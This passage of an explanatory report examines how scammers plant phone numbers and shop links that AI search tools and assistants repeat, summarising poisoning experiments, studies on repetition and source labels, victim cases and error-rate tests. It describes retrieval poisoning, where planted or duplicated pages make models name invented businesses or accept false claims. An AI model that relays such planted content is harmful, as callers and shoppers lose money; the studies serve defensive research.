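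| Program | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invented business, if retrieved | Reports naming it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The added text worked even when it was a small part of what the program read. In a second test, the researchers put about 130 words at the end of full Reddit threads. This text made up at most 4% of what was retrieved, but the reports still named the invented business in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved it.

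The topic made a large difference. When the programs retrieved text about an invented alternative to the American motoring club AAA, they named it in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers guess that a roadside assistance company blends in more easily. An airline helpline probably blends in at least as well.

Different customer service questions also lead to the same few pages. Of the 11 topics, canceling a Comcast subscription had the most user-written pages that recurred across questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited one YouTube video about canceling Comcast's Xfinity service 19 times.

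These results don't transfer directly to a question about Lufthansa's number. The programs used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and many of the questions were requests for recommendations, which have no official answer. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't run the attack on ChatGPT or Gemini without publishing false text, but they could count citations. Over the 176 questions, Gemini's research tool cited user-written pages 623 times, and OpenAI's cited them three times.

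### What a good host is worth

A team at Fudan University in China invented a concept that had no presence online, posted articles about it on the live web and asked ten AI search services about the concept. Eight of the ten cited the articles within seven days (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*).

The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. On five pairs of similar topics, articles on websites that a service already cited often showed up sooner than articles on websites it seldom cited. The best result for a seldom-cited website came only after 20 posts. A WordPress blog that the team hosted itself still had no citations after a week and 40 posts.

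Frequently cited websites weren't necessarily reliable. Liu, Hong and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sources and found that 15 had only low or medium barriers to posting from a new account. They also paid a GEO seller $14 to promote another invented topic. The seller published 13 posts on five platforms, and one AI search service cited one of them within an hour.

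Simon had a different kind of host in mind, a government or university site whose name gives its content credibility. The best test of that idea is in *Whose Facts Win?* by Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026). They showed 13 models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organization. Each table named a source, and the model had to choose which to believe. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users.

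Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell researchers, seems to contradict this. He told 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website "almost the same". The two findings could both be right if a source's name matters mainly when a model detects a conflict. Schuster and colleagues gave models two labeled sources that contradicted each other. The Cornell programs gathered text from many pages and could add an invented restaurant to a list without rejecting any of the others.

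Even then, the name may reveal little about who wrote the text. NEWSru.co.il lists the National Foundation for Cancer Research and New Zealand's Mental Health Foundation among the organizations mentioned in the Dark Sourcery study. A cancer charity may be an excellent source on cancer, but that doesn't show that a phone number on its website belongs to Delta. A scammer who can't get onto a respected site can write "official Delta helpline" on a free one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing confirms the claim.

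### Repetition as confirmation

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could outweigh a better source. They showed the models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from two social media accounts. All 13 models now favored the social media version, with an average shift of 34 percentage points.

The shift was almost as large, at 30 points, when both copies of the table carried the name of the same account. When the researchers printed the table once and listed both accounts above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models kept to the government's version.

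*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found something similar with four small models. Presenting the same 160 words in the same order as four records instead of one raised their influence by 10 to 33 percentage points.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a set of planted pages. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented news outlets supporting the claims. The table shows how many claims each model accepted.

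| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, accepted false claims much more often when given identical copies of a report. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim from a single report, so copies made little difference. Identical copies also had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its rise from 64% to 76% could be chance. But it accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently. A scammer could easily exploit this, since an AI model can reword a page in seconds.

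More copies of a report didn't always make models more likely to accept its claim. The smaller models accepted fewer claims with ten identical reports than with three. Attributing three identical reports to Reuters, AP and the BBC also made phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely to accept a claim, possibly because identical text from three rivals is unusual.

The two studies' results differ on whether copies of a claim need to come from different sources to persuade a model. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating one account's table worked nearly as well as using two accounts. In the test by Metales and colleagues, Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. However, the first study had the model choose between two conflicting facts, while the second had it judge whether a single claim was true.

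The part of Simon's explanation about apparent public opinion has good support, though repeated text can influence a model even when it all comes from one person. The part about authority has weaker support. Models favored official sources in a controlled test, but repetition reversed that preference, and the live experiment didn't test government or university sites. None of these studies tested phone numbers posted on respected sites and copied elsewhere. In that case, authority and repetition would both favor the planted number, so the combined effect could well be stronger than either alone.

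### Three pages or one?

A short calculation shows why counting copies is a mistake. Suppose an assistant finds a phone number and starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that it is Lufthansa's. It then finds a page that gives the number as Lufthansa's. If such a page is five times as likely to exist when the number is genuine as when it is false, the odds that the number is genuine rise to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

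If two more pages give the same number and their authors checked it independently, each multiplies the odds by five again:

5 × 5 × 5 = 125

The odds that the number is genuine are now 125 to 1, or about 99.2%. But if all three pages copy one original, the odds stay at 5 to 1, because the second and third copies would have been made whether or not the number was genuine. An assistant that counts the pages as three independent sources would put the chance of error below 1%, when it is actually about 17%.

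The mistake can also change which number the assistant favors. Suppose Lufthansa's own website gives a different number, and that evidence counts 50 to 1 for the airline's number. If the assistant counted the copies as three witnesses, they would count 125 to 1 for the scammer's number, and it would favor that number by 2.5 to 1. If it counted the copies once, it would favor the airline's number by 10 to 1.

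Even 5 to 1 is too high for a planted page. Scammers plant a page to pass off a false number as Lufthansa's, so an assistant that recognized the page as planted should treat it as evidence against the number.

Some language models behave as if each copy of a claim were an independent source, though they don't necessarily carry out this calculation. One model, phi4, went from accepting 21% of false claims to accepting 90% when the only new evidence was two reprints.

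Web pages often fall between pure copies and independent reports, for instance when two bloggers use the same directory and one of them also calls the number. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact values for such cases, using reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three reports if their errors are independent, as one if they are pure copies, and as about 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

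Shao and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and told them how closely the reports depended on each other. When the reports were independent, an instruction to count each source only once added almost exactly as much error to both models' answers as the rule itself produces. This implies that their answers without the instruction were nearly perfect. The best models can apparently do the arithmetic when told where the evidence came from, but search results for Lufthansa's phone number don't include that information.

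### One confident sentence

Doubt can also disappear when the assistant writes its answer. In one of the Cornell tests, a line added to a Reddit thread told readers to choose an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, for authentic Mexican food near Austin. The finished report described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended", which sounds like a general opinion. The report cited the thread, but a reader would have to open it to see that the recommendation came from one line.

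Metales and colleagues measured the loss of doubt more directly by letting models answer "Unsure". Phi4 was unsure about 68% of the false claims after one report but only 4% after three copies, and it called the other 96% true. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsure about 89% of the claims after one report, 41% after three copies and none after three differently worded reports.

An assistant has especially little room to express doubt about a phone number. If sources disagree about whether a hotel is quiet, it can write that reviews are mixed, but it can't average two phone numbers. It has to give both or pick one, and when it picks one, the reader can't tell from the answer that another page listed a different number.

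### When the company publishes no number

Assistants are less likely to accept a false claim when it contradicts something the model learned in training. Metales and colleagues also tested false claims that contradicted well-known facts, and three copies of a claim raised phi4's acceptance rate only from 7% to 24%. The rate reached 90% for false claims about invented people. A little-used customer service number is probably closer to an invented person than to a well-known fact, because it appeared rarely or never in the model's training data.

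The web may not supply the answer either. Researchers at Microsoft use the term "data void" for a topic on which the available information is limited, nonexistent or deeply problematic. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives an example. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in an attack on Ukraine. No such pilot existed, so there was hardly any earlier coverage to contradict the story, and several chatbots repeated it. The same chatbots mostly did well on questions about the massacre in Bucha, which news organizations had covered in many languages.

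Companies create similar gaps when they make their phone numbers hard to find. Some want customers to use a chat window, which costs less to staff, so they put the number several clicks deep or show it only to logged-in users. An assistant's search may never reach it, while scammers' pages are open to everyone and give a number in the first line. If the search misses the real number, the calculation above loses the 50-to-1 evidence for it, and only the copies remain.

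The gap is widest when no phone line exists. Facebook doesn't run a general support line for ordinary users, so a page that offers one is almost certainly wrong. Someone who asks for "the Facebook support number" assumes there is one, and a search for those words will mostly find pages that list one. Few people have a reason to write a page saying that Facebook has no such number, while a scammer can write hundreds giving a false one.

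A gap can also open after a company has been easy to find for years. *ChatGPT empoisonné* (Baba Aissa, 2026) summarizes a Guardian investigation into cloned online shops that appeared in ChatGPT's answers. The scammers had taken advantage of the disappearance of a well-known brand's website while people were still asking for the brand.

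## What happens on the call, and what do people lose?

A customer who calls a planted number already has a reason for the call, such as a canceled flight or a locked account. The scammer doesn't have to invent one, as phone scammers usually do when they call their victims, and only has to sound like the company and ask for a payment or account details.

### Alex Rivlin's cruise shuttle

The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes the best-documented call that began with an AI answer. Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's phone number in the cruise line's app, so he searched Google and called a number highlighted in an AI Overview.

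The representative knew what the Venice shuttles cost and where they picked up passengers. When Rivlin questioned some fees and gratuities, the representative explained them persuasively. He then offered to waive the shuttle fees, an offer that costs a scammer nothing and can win over a doubtful caller. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. The Post doesn't explain what the $768 was for if the shuttle was free.

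Rivlin noticed an unfamiliar company name on the charge. Two bogus charges appeared the next day, so he canceled the card and got the charges reversed.

The Post's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst who studies how consumers search, then found that Google and ChatGPT also gave the number as the customer service line for other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess. This finding doesn't depend on Rivlin's memory of what was on his screen, and it suggests that one call center was answering for several competing companies. Callers make this easier because they usually name the company they want in their first sentence.

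The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, dates the case to August 15, 2025. This is probably when the story came out rather than when Rivlin called, because he called before his trip and was home again when the Post published the story.

### The Points Guy's investigation

Couch-Friedman, who described Marcia Hannon's search for Swiss International Air Lines, handles readers' complaints for the travel website The Points Guy. In October 2026 she wrote that she regularly works with travelers who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number that Google recommended.

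The trick she described relies on planted PDFs like those ZeroFox found in 2025. Scammers hack the sites of universities, charities, religious institutions, museums and government bodies, then publish PDFs there written to attract Google's software. The sites' administrators don't see the files. This can happen if no page on the site links to them, since staff browsing the site won't come across them but Google can still find them through links from other sites. Couch-Friedman found that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search, were presenting scam numbers from such pages as official ones.

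When Hannon called, apparently in July 2026, the man who answered told her he would change her group's tickets and refund the old ones if she signed a credit card authorization form. The form arrived by email with the Swiss logo on it, and she signed it and sent it straight back. Moments later, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from WHOP, a digital marketplace that has nothing to do with the airline.

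The $4,500 charge came to $750 for each of the six people, a plausible price for new tickets from Boston to Geneva. The promised refund would also have made the charge look temporary. Hannon hung up, reported the fraud, and learned that American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and hadn't approved it.

Her case is weaker evidence about AI answers than Rivlin's. Couch-Friedman wrote that Hannon dialed "the number Google displayed", which could have come from an AI Overview, an ordinary link or an ad. A more specific complaint about the same airline appears on the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker, where Americans post their own accounts of scams. Someone wrote there that Google's AI assistant on an Apple device had supplied a fake number for Swiss. The caller gave the impostor some personal information. The bureau publishes these accounts as victims tell them, so this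 one is unconfirmed.

### A real service at an inflated price

Some callers get roughly what they asked for but pay far too much. *Customers Are Getting Scammed When They Google Airline Phone Numbers*, a post on the airline blog View from the Wing, describes a woman whose flights were canceled while she was traveling with her granddaughter. People posing as Delta agents charged her $1,000 to move them both to flights the next day. Airlines normally rebook passengers for free after canceling a flight, so the whole $1,000 was probably an overcharge. Delta covered the cost nine months later.

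That number came from her travel agency, not from Google or a chatbot. The same blog describes scammers who took over an old Singapore Airlines number and charged high fees for services that are normally free, such as help with seat assignments. Scammers who do this don't have to plant a page, because a legitimate travel guide that still lists the old number will send readers to them, and so will an assistant that retrieves the guide.

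AARP describes a variant in which scammers direct travelers to an independent booking agency, which books the flight and adds a hefty fee. Customers who receive a valid ticket may not realize that anything went wrong. Those who do notice have a harder time making a complaint than someone with no ticket, because the agency can point to the flight it booked.

### Stolen card and account details

Other call centers want information more than a fee. The research company Graphika found an AI-generated search summary that promoted a fake support number for Apple Pay, whose operators asked callers for sensitive account information. Graphika linked the scam to a broader campaign against users of payment services, including Venmo and Cash App.

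Victims of this kind of theft can lose more than the price quoted on the phone. A thief who gets into a payment account may be able to empty it, and one who has a card number can keep charging the card until the owner or the bank notices. Rivlin's two extra charges may have been the start of such repeated charges.

Calls to a bank suit this kind of theft especially well because customers expect a bank to check their identity. A real bank may ask for a name, a date of birth and a code sent by text message, and a scammer can ask for the same things while trying to log in to the customer's account. The bank's genuine code then arrives during the call, which makes the scammer more convincing.

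*When Your Voice Assistant Calls a Scammer* (2026), by The White Hatter, a Canadian group that teaches online safety, describes a person who asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to call their bank and reached a scammer. The group helped this person in late October. It blames both manipulated search results and manipulated AI assistants, so the number may have come from an ordinary listing. A customer whose voice assistant dials by itself may never look at the number.

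### A payment for nothing

A caller can also pay and receive nothing. This would probably have happened to Hannon if American Express had approved the $4,500 charge, since a digital marketplace has no obvious way to change a Swiss ticket.

A customer of Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company, lost more than $3,400 after calling a support number shown by Google, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Swiggy offers support only by chat, so any support phone number for it is fake. Particle News included the case in a summary about AI Overviews and AI Mode but attributed the number only to Google, so it may have come from an ordinary search result. The loss is far more than a food order costs, which suggests that the scammer stole from the customer's account rather than charging for a delivery, but the summary doesn't include enough detail to confirm this.

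AARP's podcast episode *Frequent Flier Lands in a $12,000 Scam* involves a much larger sum. A traveler named David called a fake Lufthansa number after the airline changed the schedule of his trip to Budapest. In its description of the episode, AARP doesn't say where he found the number.

| Caller | Source of the number | Amount or information at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Rivlin | AI Overview | $768, plus two bogus charges | Charges reversed |
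| Marcia Hannon | Google, type of result unclear | $4,500 | Card company blocked the charge |
| Swiggy customer | Google, type of result unclear | More than $3,400 | Lost |
| Delta passenger | Travel agency | $1,000 | Delta paid after nine months |
| Swiss customer on Scam Tracker | Google's AI assistant, according to the caller | Personal information | Given to the scammer |

The sums in these stories are often larger than what the victim finally lost. Hannon lost none of the $4,500, and the Delta passenger was out of pocket for nine months. But Couch-Friedman warns that banks and card companies are becoming less willing to refund such charges. The cases also probably overrepresent large charges, since people are more likely to write to a columnist or newspaper about thousands of dollars than about a $60 fee for choosing a seat.

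### What the September report documents

Press accounts of Dark Sourcery agree most clearly on overcharging, which is the only outcome Globes describes. NEWSru.co.il adds that the operator may ask for bank card details, and mako also lists stolen logins and extracted money. None of the three names a victim or gives an amount lost.

The researchers counted brands but not victims. Journalists and consumer groups describe what happened to a few callers but did not count how many others there were. Rivlin's case connects an AI Overview to a fraudulent charge, but it happened a year before Dark Sourcery, and nothing published ties it to the same people.

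### Why callers believe the number

Travelers in a hurry may not notice that they have landed on a fake site, according to ECC Germany, a consumer advice center that has seen fake hotlines for Ryanair, Air Canada, Delta and the booking site Opodo. An AI answer shows the number without the site around it, so travelers have no chance to notice that the site is fake.

Slow service from the real company can make the fake one look better. Hannon had spent more than an hour in a chat queue that didn't move, so she was relieved when a person answered her call at once. On another day, such quick service from an airline might have made her suspicious.

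The customer gives the scammer much of what he needs to sound genuine. A caller who wants to change a flight will usually give a surname and a booking code, which are enough to open the reservation on many airlines' websites. The scammer can then read out the flight times and the other passengers' names, as a real agent would. The representative Rivlin spoke to may not have needed to look up a reservation, since shuttle prices and pickup points are the kind of information a cruise line publishes for its passengers.

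People may also trust a phone number more because a chatbot gave it to them. A Pennsylvania State University study, which NEWSru.co.il covered a few days before the Dark Sourcery report, found that people trusted information from a chatbot more when it sounded lively, friendly and human. This applies better to ChatGPT or a voice assistant than to an AI Overview, which is a block of text on a results page. People may trust AI Overviews because they are familiar instead. In a Pew Research Center survey, 45% of American adults reported seeing AI summaries in search results often or extremely often.

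Experience with technology doesn't seem to protect people much. "I'm pretty technologically advanced, and I fell for this," Rivlin told The Washington Post. He noticed odd things during the purchase, including the company name on the charge, but didn't stop in time. In both his case and Hannon's, most of the warning signs came from the card charge, which appeared only after they had agreed to pay.

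### Do 92% of users fail to check?

Globes opened its article by stating that 92% of users accept AI answers as fact without verifying them. Mako credited the figure to the trends website Exploding Topics. The figure comes from a survey described in *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025), but the survey doesn't support the claim.

The survey asked Americans how often they click the source links in AI Overviews, and 7.71% answered "always". The press described the other 92.29%, who gave any other answer, as people who don't verify. Some accounts say 91%, but the survey's figure rounds to 92%.

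The 92% consists of the 10.97% who usually click the links, a little over 40% who rarely or never do, and about the same share who sometimes do. Only 8.5% of respondents always trusted AI Overviews, while about 61% sometimes did and 21% never did.

Clicking a link is also a poor measure of whether someone has checked a phone number. A bank customer who ignores the links and uses the number on the back of their card has checked properly, but would count among the 92%. Someone who always clicks could open the planted page, see the same number there and feel reassured. The survey didn't cover phone numbers or chatbots such as ChatGPT.

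The sample is also limited, because only the 1,027 of 1,115 respondents who said they had noticed an increase in AI-generated content answered the main questions. Exploding Topics belongs to Semrush, which sells tools for tracking how often AI assistants mention a brand, so it has an interest in showing that people read the AI answer and don't look further.

In a later survey, from April 2026, the marketing company Clear Spark Digital (2026) asked 2,127 American adults about something closer to what Globes described. Among those who used AI, 17.4% said they always verified its information. The other 83% or so don't always check, but many of them may when money is involved. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts of their habits, and people probably remember themselves as more careful than they are.

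### Official loss figures

The FBI counted nearly $893 million in losses from complaints involving AI in 2025, according to *Scam Intelligence Report*, an article by AI CERTS, a company that sells AI certifications. That total isn't specific to business impersonation, and it doesn't separate out losses from calls that began with an AI answer.

A complaint can involve AI because the scammer used it, for example to clone a relative's voice. In Rivlin's case, the victim used AI and the scammer was a person on the phone. Someone in his position might report a fake cruise line or a stolen card number without mentioning the search. The $893 million could therefore leave out losses from many such calls and include much unrelated fraud.

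To count these calls, an agency would have to ask victims where they found the number, and many couldn't answer precisely. Hannon remembered that the number came from Google. The AI Overview may have changed or disappeared by the time someone fills in a complaint form. A customer who paid too much for a valid ticket may never file a complaint.

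## How often do assistants give wrong or fraudulent contact details?

Complaint totals don't show how many callers got the number from an AI assistant, so several companies and universities have tested the assistants' answers. The failure rates they found vary from 0.6% to 44%, largely because the tests counted different things.

Wrong, fraudulent and harmful answers each have their own rate. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an assistant for Delta's phone number, and 100 of them get a number that isn't on Delta's contact pages. Most of those 100 numbers might lead to a baggage office or a dead line. If five people get a scam call center's number, the wrong rate is 10% and the fraudulent rate is 0.5%. If three of the five call and one pays, the harm rate is 0.1%. Reporting the wrong rate as the harm rate would exaggerate the harm a hundredfold.

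### Phone numbers that don't match

After a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had given a scam number for Chase, the agency Seer Interactive put 178 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta's assistant, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions, such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?", were almost exactly what a stranded traveler would ask.

The assistants gave a phone number 91% of the time, and 99% of the time for airlines. Seer then looked for each number on the company's own customer service pages and found 64% of them. It reported the remaining 36% as its headline figure.

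A number can fail that check and still reach the right company. Seer gives the hotel group IHG as an example. An AI Overview gave a number partly spelled out in letters, another answer took a different number from the complaints site Pissed Consumer, and IHG's own website lists several numbers by country. Seer accepts that all of these numbers may reach IHG.

The error rate also depends heavily on the reference list. When Seer compared the numbers with the companies' Google business listings, only 27% matched, perhaps because those listings tend to give a head office number. By that standard, the headline error rate would have been 73%.

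Seer also checked whether the number appeared on the page the assistant cited, and it did 93% of the time. So the assistants probably copied most of the mismatched numbers rather than making them up. Third-party sites supplied 59% of the citations, and the most common was GetHuman, a customer service directory. A page planted by a scammer would also pass Seer's check, because the fake number does appear on it.

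Seer's results don't separate scammers' numbers from outdated ones or from genuine lines missing from the company's pages. The 36% should still be an upper limit on fraudulent numbers in Seer's sample, because a scammer's number shouldn't appear on the company's own website.

I would put less weight on Seer's ranking of the assistants.

Seer ranks Gemini first at 89% and ChatGPT last at 68%, but seven scores of 68% or more can't average 64%, so the ranking probably uses a different measure. Seer also sells GEO services, and a high error rate gives companies a reason to buy them. Its article is undated, so it's unclear which model versions were tested.

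Seer Interactive's later test, *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*, covers 1,562 prompts about the agency itself from May and June 2026. On average, the assistants answered accurately 66% of the time, answered inaccurately 2.8% of the time, and gave no answer the rest of the time. The failure rate is therefore 34% if a missing answer counts as a failure and 2.8% if it doesn't. Claude declined most often, at 46.3%, and had the lowest rate of inaccurate answers, at 1.1%. Getting no answer is inconvenient for someone who needs a bank's phone number, but much safer than getting a wrong one.

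### Risky shops

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, ran a test more closely related to fraud. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock, and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives some of the questions, such as whether a brand ships internationally and what its regional websites are.

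Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, and in about 9% overall. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) uses "risky" for shops posing as a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. The dangers differ, since a counterfeit seller may deliver a fake bag, a shop posing as the brand may deliver nothing, and an abandoned address is harmless until a scammer takes it over.

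Podqi also counted answers that mentioned a risky shop only to warn against it. Of the answers with a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. About 5% of all answers in the test therefore recommended a risky shop.

ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its risky answers. If Podqi collected the same number of answers from each assistant, ChatGPT gave about 43 of the roughly 55 warnings, and the other two assistants warned in only about 3% of their risky answers. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is therefore narrower when only answers without warnings are counted. ChatGPT showed a risky shop without a warning in about 6% of its answers, and Gemini did so in nearly 4%.

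The share of answers with risky addresses also varied by type of question, and was 16% for questions about international delivery and regional shops. Assistants sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones.

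The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. The assistants may have improved, or they may have retrieved different pages. Either way, rates measured a few weeks apart can differ widely. Podqi didn't measure how many shoppers click such links or lose money, and it has a commercial interest in brands worrying about the problem.

The scam-checking service Ask Silver found individual cases but not a rate. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) describes cloned shops that took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. ChatGPT had linked to clones of two British retailers, the shoe and bag brand Russell & Bromley and the home furnishings chain Dunelm. Futurism reported that one request that produced the fake shops was for "popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags". The request didn't mention an official website or a discount.

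Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had its own website, but Dunelm still sells through its official site, so a missing website can't explain both clones. Ask Silver's cases show that ChatGPT sent shoppers toward working scams, but not how often, because there is no count of the questions asked.

### Login pages and invented addresses

People still cite an older figure, from Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, as evidence that assistants send a third of users to the wrong place. In 2025, Netcraft asked the GPT-4.1 family of models where to log in to 50 brands, using simple questions worded as if from someone who had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave addresses on 97 distinct domains (registered names such as example.com).

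- 64 domains, or 66%, belonged to the right brand.
- 28, or 29%, were unregistered, parked or inactive.
- 5, or 5%, belonged to unrelated but legitimate businesses.

None of the three groups consists of working phishing sites, so the 34% is the share of addresses that were wrong, not the share that were fraudulent. It is also a share of distinct domains rather than of answers. If a model gives lufthansa.com 99 times and an invented address once, half of its distinct domains are wrong but only 1% of its answers are. Alger (2025), in *Phishing Scams Can Deceive Large Language Models*, wrote that more than one in three individuals "were sent" to a site unconnected with the brand, but Netcraft's test involved no such individuals.

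Netcraft found one live scam outside the test. Perplexity's top link for a Wells Fargo login was an imitation of the bank's page, hosted on Google Sites, and the real site appeared further down. Netcraft sells services that detect and remove such pages. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4.1, so the percentages for that model are mainly of historical interest.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a much larger test on two small models released in 2025. It sent them 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million distinct web addresses. Security systems flagged 0.61% of the addresses as malicious. About a sixth of those, or roughly one in a thousand of all the addresses, were for phishing, and most of the rest involved malware.

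Even that low rate may not apply to ordinary users. Unit 42 wrote prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. It also counted distinct addresses, as Netcraft had counted distinct domains, so the result doesn't show how often a model would repeat a malicious address.

A far larger share of the addresses, 37%, did not work. About half of those pointed to invented pages on real websites, but Unit 42 also found around 250,000 domains that anyone could register. Scammers registered some of the domains on its watch list 18 to 51 days after Unit 42 identified them. A wrong answer can therefore become fraudulent without any change in the model. Phone numbers carry a similar risk, and scammers have taken over an old Singapore Airlines number.

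### An academic test and an old search study

University researchers have less commercial interest in their results, but their percentages also need careful reading. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, tested seven services, including the lesser-known TextCortex and the Chinese assistants Doubao and Kimi. They took 100 websites they had confirmed as harmful, had a model pick five keywords from each site's headings and description, and turned these into everyday questions. The table shows the most serious result for each of the 100 questions.

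| Service | Cited a malicious site without a warning | Cited one with a warning or the official site | Listed one only among its sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 5 | 4 | 31 |
| Copilot | 11 | 6 | No source list |
| Perplexity Pro | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Doubao | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| TextCortex | 29 | 2 | 13 |
| Kimi | 40 | 6 | 14 |
| Grok | 44 | 4 | 16 |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would encounter, because every question began with a harmful site's wording. The sites included gambling, piracy and adult content as well as scams. But all seven services received the same questions, so their rates can be compared, at least for the versions available around the start of 2025.

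ChatGPT retrieved malicious sites for 40 of the 100 questions but cited one without a warning for only five. An assistant that filters its sources well could protect some people who would have clicked a harmful link in a list of search results.

Ordinary search had a serious problem with fake support numbers long before AI Overviews. In *By Hook or by Crook*, Srinivasan, Alam and colleagues (2017) ran 2,600 technical support queries a day through five search engines, including Google, Bing and Yahoo, over eight months in 2016 and 2017. They found that 54% of the distinct links in the ordinary results and 72% of those in the ads led to scam pages with toll-free numbers.

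The researchers built their queries from the wording of known scam sites and collected up to 100 results for each, so those figures don't mean that half the results on a typical screen were scams. Scammers also used many links per site. When the researchers counted websites instead of links, the scam share of ordinary results fell from 54% to 17.5%. More popular searches tended to return fewer scam links, and on Google about a fifth of the scam links reached the top 25 results.

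The study is too old to show whether a traveler in 2026 is safer using a list of links or an assistant. A fair comparison would use the same phone number questions for both, on the same days, and check every number the same way.

### What the percentages have in common

| Measurement | What counts as a failure | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer Interactive, phone numbers | Number missing from the company's service pages | Phone numbers given | 36% |
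| Podqi | Risky shop mentioned | Answers | 4% to 15% |
| Netcraft | Domain not owned by the brand | Distinct domains | 34% |
| Unit 42 | Address flagged as malicious | Distinct addresses | 0.61% |
| Luo and colleagues | Malicious site cited without a warning | Questions built from malicious sites | 5% to 44% |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Support scam page | Distinct links in ordinary results | 54% |

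This table doesn't show a trend. Netcraft's 34% in 2025 and Podqi's 9% in 2026 aren't comparable, because Netcraft counted wrong login domains and Podqi counted answers that mentioned risky shops.

Comparisons within a single study are safer, but even the rankings differ between studies. ChatGPT ranked first of the seven services that Luo and colleagues tested, second of three in Podqi's test and last of seven in Seer's phone number test. Gemini beat ChatGPT in the last two, but when Seer asked the assistants about Seer itself, Gemini's answers were inaccurate 4.3% of the time and ChatGPT's 1.3%. None of these tests shows whether ChatGPT or Gemini gives out fewer scam phone numbers.

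Podqi found more risky links for smaller brands, and Netcraft similarly reported that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global banks. Customers of regional banks may therefore face a higher risk than tests of well-known brands suggest, although neither company counted phone numbers.

None of these figures estimates the share of phone number answers that lead to a scam call center. Seer studied phone number answers but didn't identify which led to scammers. Podqi, Unit 42, and Luo and colleagues looked for harmful websites instead, and the Israeli team's 374 is a count of brands. The share is above zero, since Aurascape and The Washington Post both found scam numbers in assistants' answers, and it was at most about 36% for Seer's questions. Travelers can't tell from this range whether the risk is closer to one call in three or one in 10,000.

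## What did Google, OpenAI and the impersonated companies reply?

Google and OpenAI both rejected the Israeli researchers' reports of fake numbers. The two companies could probably estimate the risk better than any outsider, because they can search their own records for known scam numbers.

According to Globes, Google replied that misleading information generated by AI was "out of scope" for its vulnerability reward program, through which it receives, and often pays for, reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a language model's answers vary from one query to the next. The researchers also contacted the security teams of some of the impersonated companies. Most replied that nobody had broken into their systems, so they had neither the duty nor the means to deal with the problem.

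The public knows about these replies mainly from the researchers. Globes quoted only a few words from Google and OpenAI and carried no comment from either company's press office. It didn't name the impersonated companies that replied or say how many there were, so "most" could mean three out of four or 30 out of 40.

NEWSru.co.il, relying on Israel Defense, reported OpenAI's reply slightly differently, saying the results could not be reproduced *consistently*. That would leave open the possibility that OpenAI's staff saw a fake number in some attempts, whereas "not reproducible" sounds as if they never did.

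Globes's headline says that the tech giants "deny liability", which suggests that they deny legal responsibility for customers' losses, but the article describes only rejected security reports. A company can refuse to pay a researcher for a report without taking a view on whether it owes a scammed customer money.

### What Google's reward program excludes

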